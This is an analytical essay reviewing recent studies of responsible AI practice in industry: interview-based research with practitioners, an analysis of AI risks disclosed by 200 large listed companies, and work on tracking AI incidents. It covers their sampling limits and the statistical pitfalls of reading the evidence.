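Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and general databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Each study had to involve research with industry practitioners specifically on AI. In the general databases they read only the first 300 results of each search, so they may have missed work in management and medical journals. All nine authors had written papers that met the criteria and five work at Microsoft, so they know the field well but were partly reviewing their own work.

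Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, which averaged 27 participants each, or roughly 2,900 interviewees in total. Another 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops, sometimes alongside interviews.

| Subject | Earlier studies | Studies since 2023 | What still gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work | Even staff without a formal role in responsible AI recognise its importance | Too little knowledge or training (more than 120 studies) |
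| Roles | Individual enthusiasts did the work, and some found bias by accident | Companies have specialist posts and set procedures | Product development gets priority (more than 120 studies) |
| Tools and guidance | Many participants had never used a fairness toolkit | Practitioners adapt toolkits, checklists and the NIST framework to their own work | Guidance does not fit the application, sector or stage of development (more than 100 studies) |
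| Outside views | Developers rarely consulted users | Users help test some systems, usually late in development | Cost, privacy rules and lack of access |

Most of the apparent progress comes from comparing different people at different times. Someone who volunteers for a study of AI fairness in 2024 may work for a more careful company than someone who volunteered in 2019. Vaast, whose work the review covers, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought the field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Their interviews are better evidence of a change in attitudes, but they don't show what their employers did differently.

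Having a tool also doesn't guarantee that staff use it well. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to justify their model. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the applicant's sex from the data, which often fails because other variables, such as a career break, can still indicate a person's sex. Both groups would have told a manager that they had addressed fairness.

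The table's last column counts the studies that mention a problem, so it doesn't measure the share of companies that have it. Suppose only 10% of companies give responsible AI too little support. A study with 27 interviewees from different companies, chosen at random, would still have a 94% chance (1 − 0.9²⁷) of including at least one person from such a company. Nearly every study could then report a problem that most companies don't have. The review is strong evidence that these obstacles occur in many places and have persisted through several years of new tools, but it doesn't show how common they are.

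Larger samples support much of what the small studies found. Skouloudis and Venkatraman's participants in European finance also described scarce skills and competing priorities, and McCormack and colleagues' participants in Ireland and the UK described companies rushing to deploy AI. Hospitals' complaint that frameworks offer principles without procedures is common in other industries. Several of the reviewed studies also found that it becomes unclear who is responsible when a system contains parts from several companies. In one of them, Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can no longer see who did what.

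The review also suggests that some earlier findings are out of date or not typical. In 2023 every participant in McGee's study said there was no best practice to guide them, but Deng and colleagues cite many later studies of companies with established procedures. These may not be the best procedures, but firms now have more examples to copy. Privacy came first in all four of the review's studies that compared practitioners' priorities, which fits the IBM developers' concern about leaks. The few IBM developers who ranked discriminatory actions put them last, but this may not be typical of developers elsewhere, because fairness ranked high in two of the four studies and low in the other two.

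Most studies in the review focused on machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists, and user researchers and designers. Few covered the legal, compliance and purchasing staff who would know how AI fits into a bank's enterprise risk management, so the review is of limited use for understanding regulated firms and can't settle McGee's question of whether existing frameworks are adequate. Most of the studies also concerned older kinds of AI, so they provide little evidence on whether generative AI is harder to govern, as many of Skouloudis and Venkatraman's participants believed.

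Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, even though Singapore has some of the most detailed guidance for financial firms. The figures for other regions are less clear. Deng and colleagues write in one place that about 80% of the studies included people from the United States, but in another that 38% recruited there.

Few studies are long-term, only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments. So even this large body of research contains very little evidence on whether any practice reduces harm.

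### What 200 large companies acknowledge in public

For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues read what companies publish instead of relying on volunteers. They took the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value in December 2025, then drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Unlike the interview samples, this one allows statistical estimates for a defined population. But it leaves out small firms and unlisted companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

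The researchers collected 539 documents, mostly in early 2026, including an annual report from every company. They searched for passages about AI and had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare each passage with a list of 24 AI risks. A human reviewer then used the evidence to decide which risks each company had acknowledged. A statement counted if the company recognised that a risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

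The researchers also had people code 500 passages independently. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. However, one pair of human coders agreed only moderately on whether a passage acknowledged any risk, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is partly a matter of judgement.

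Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. Their estimate uses 100 companies drawn at random from the other 900, each of which represents nine. About 65 of those 100 must have acknowledged no risks, since 32 + (9 × 65) gives 617 companies in 1,000.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
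|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 19% |
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% |
| AI used for fraud and scams | 29% | 11% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% |
| Decisions that are hard to explain | 19% | 7% |
| Unreliable performance | 18% | 4% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 15% | 2% |
| People relying on AI too much or using it unsafely | 6% | 2% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 4% | 1% |
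| Interactions between AI agents | 1% | Under 1% |

Two of the most common entries, cyberattacks and fraud, mainly concern criminals who use AI against a company or its customers. A bank can warn investors about deepfake scams without explaining how it manages its own credit model.

The risks that fewer companies acknowledged are more relevant to the controls in the earlier studies. Only 6% of the largest companies publicly acknowledged the risk of relying too much on AI, which can defeat the human oversight that many firms depend on. And 4% acknowledged that AI may work less well for some groups, which is the problem hospitals' bias checks usually look for.

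Despite their long experience of managing risk, the 21 financial companies among the largest 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 AI risks each, the same as the whole group. Companies in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, averaged 7.1.

### Disclosure and expert opinion

Saeri and colleagues compared these results with a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated the same risks over three rounds. The risks experts considered most severe were not the ones companies acknowledged most. The correlation was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data don't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

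Some of this mismatch is reasonable. Experts rated the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI as one of the most severe risks, but none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it. A supermarket chain can do little about this risk through its own risk framework, so omitting it is not evidence that the chain manages its AI badly.

Comparing companies with the risks to their own sector is more informative. Among the 100 largest companies, the share acknowledging a risk was 7.4 percentage points higher for each one-point increase in their sector's vulnerability to it on the experts' five-point scale. Companies therefore seem to pay some attention to their own exposure, but when experts judged a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that sector still failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

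Experts also judged how responsible companies were for each risk according to their role, such as developing AI or deploying it. Companies were no more likely to publicly acknowledge the risks for which experts held them most responsible than other risks. This resembles the case of the IBM developers who saw some risks as another team's job, although it can't show whether the companies reasoned in the same way.

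### Why silence is hard to interpret

A company can manage a risk well without publishing anything about it, or publish a policy that nobody follows. In an invented example, half of 1,000 companies manage AI risk well. Of those, 45% publicly acknowledge a risk, compared with 31% of the rest. That makes 380 companies in total, or 38%, which matches the estimate for the largest companies. A company picked at random from those 380 has a 59% chance of managing AI risk well, compared with 44% for one that acknowledges nothing. Disclosure is informative in this example, but not enough to judge a single company.

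Mitigations have the same weakness. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risk but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without identifying a risk it addressed. Companies that reported both a risk and a measure seldom connected them, and readers could not tell whether, for example, an ethics committee dealt with biased lending or with copyright.

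The researchers emailed companies to fill gaps in the record, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the research group's other funders were in the sample. The researchers say that no funder influenced the results.

These findings give some support to ASIC's conclusion that firms were not telling customers enough about AI. They contradict the impression from IBM that discrimination is a low priority, since 85% of the companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged it. The lawyers and communications staff who help write public documents may have different priorities from developers, or they may know that discrimination can lead to lawsuits. The study can't show whether human oversight works, whether inventories are complete or how much shadow AI a company has.

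### How risk professionals follow AI incidents

Firms could estimate AI risks partly from incidents at other organisations. For *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals in nine sectors between January and April 2026, 31 by video interview and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom they had already consulted, so the two samples contain 57 different people.

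Interviewees in every sector kept up with incidents through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In financial services, compliance teams relied on news links that colleagues shared informally. A bank can learn from these methods about a type of failure it had not considered, but not whether that failure is becoming more common. This supports McGee's finding that firms lacked metrics for AI risk, and shows that the problem persisted nearly three years later in a wider range of organisations.

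One survey result needs correcting before anyone uses it. Mengesha and colleagues write that respondents had most difficulty knowing which risks were increasing or decreasing, but their table labels a score of 5 as "very easy", and 23 of the 44 respondents gave a 4 or 5. The labels are probably reversed, in which case 23 respondents found it hard and 13 found it easy.

Forty-one of the 44 survey respondents rated the need for better ways to estimate incident severity at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 40 did the same for tracking changes over time. However, the researchers had developed a method for these purposes and asked respondents about it, which probably encouraged favourable answers. Some interviewees had less use for incident data because existing policies and controls determined most of their work, rather like the firms in McGee's study that kept their frameworks unchanged. The consultations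 provide little evidence about hospitals because only two interviewees and no survey respondents worked in healthcare.

### What incident counts leave out

Public databases hold thousands of AI incidents, most of them from news reports. Before a case enters a database, somebody has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The people who maintain the database then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If 70% of cases passed each of these six steps, only about 12% would reach the database. If people got better at noticing harm, so that 90% passed the first step, the count would rise by 29% even though AI had caused no more harm than before.

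Some harms are far less likely than others to be reported. A shocking chatbot answer can become news within hours, while a credit model that penalises people in certain postcodes may never attract a reporter or a lawsuit, particularly outside the English-speaking world. A bank that set its priorities by counting reported incidents could therefore worry too much about its chatbot and too little about its credit model.

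The other missing figure is exposure, meaning how often people use a system in circumstances where it could cause harm. For example, US companies must report certain self-driving car crashes to the road safety regulator, and the matching reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell by 42%. With their other set of figures, the fall is only about 7%. Even where the law requires crash reports, uncertainty about mileage greatly affects the estimated change in the crash rate.

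Financial firms have much worse data on AI-enabled cyberattacks. The researchers found one matching case in the AI Incident Database for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. Verizon's annual reports on data breaches record 927 in finance and insurance in the first period and 1,300 in the second, but the number at large firms fell from 117 to 50. In most cases Verizon did not know the firm's size, and no source recorded whether the attackers had used AI. A risk officer at a large bank could therefore use these figures to argue either that the danger was rising or that it was falling.

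A firm can fill part of the gap from its own records, because it knows how many decisions its systems make. This works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a bank's AI agent has made 10,000 payments without a serious error. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3 in 10,000, or up to 300 serious errors a year if the agent makes a million payments a year. If 20 banks pooled similar error-free records, the bound would fall to 15 a year. This pooled bound is valid only if the banks use much the same agent for much the same kind of payment, and each checks carefully enough to find errors.
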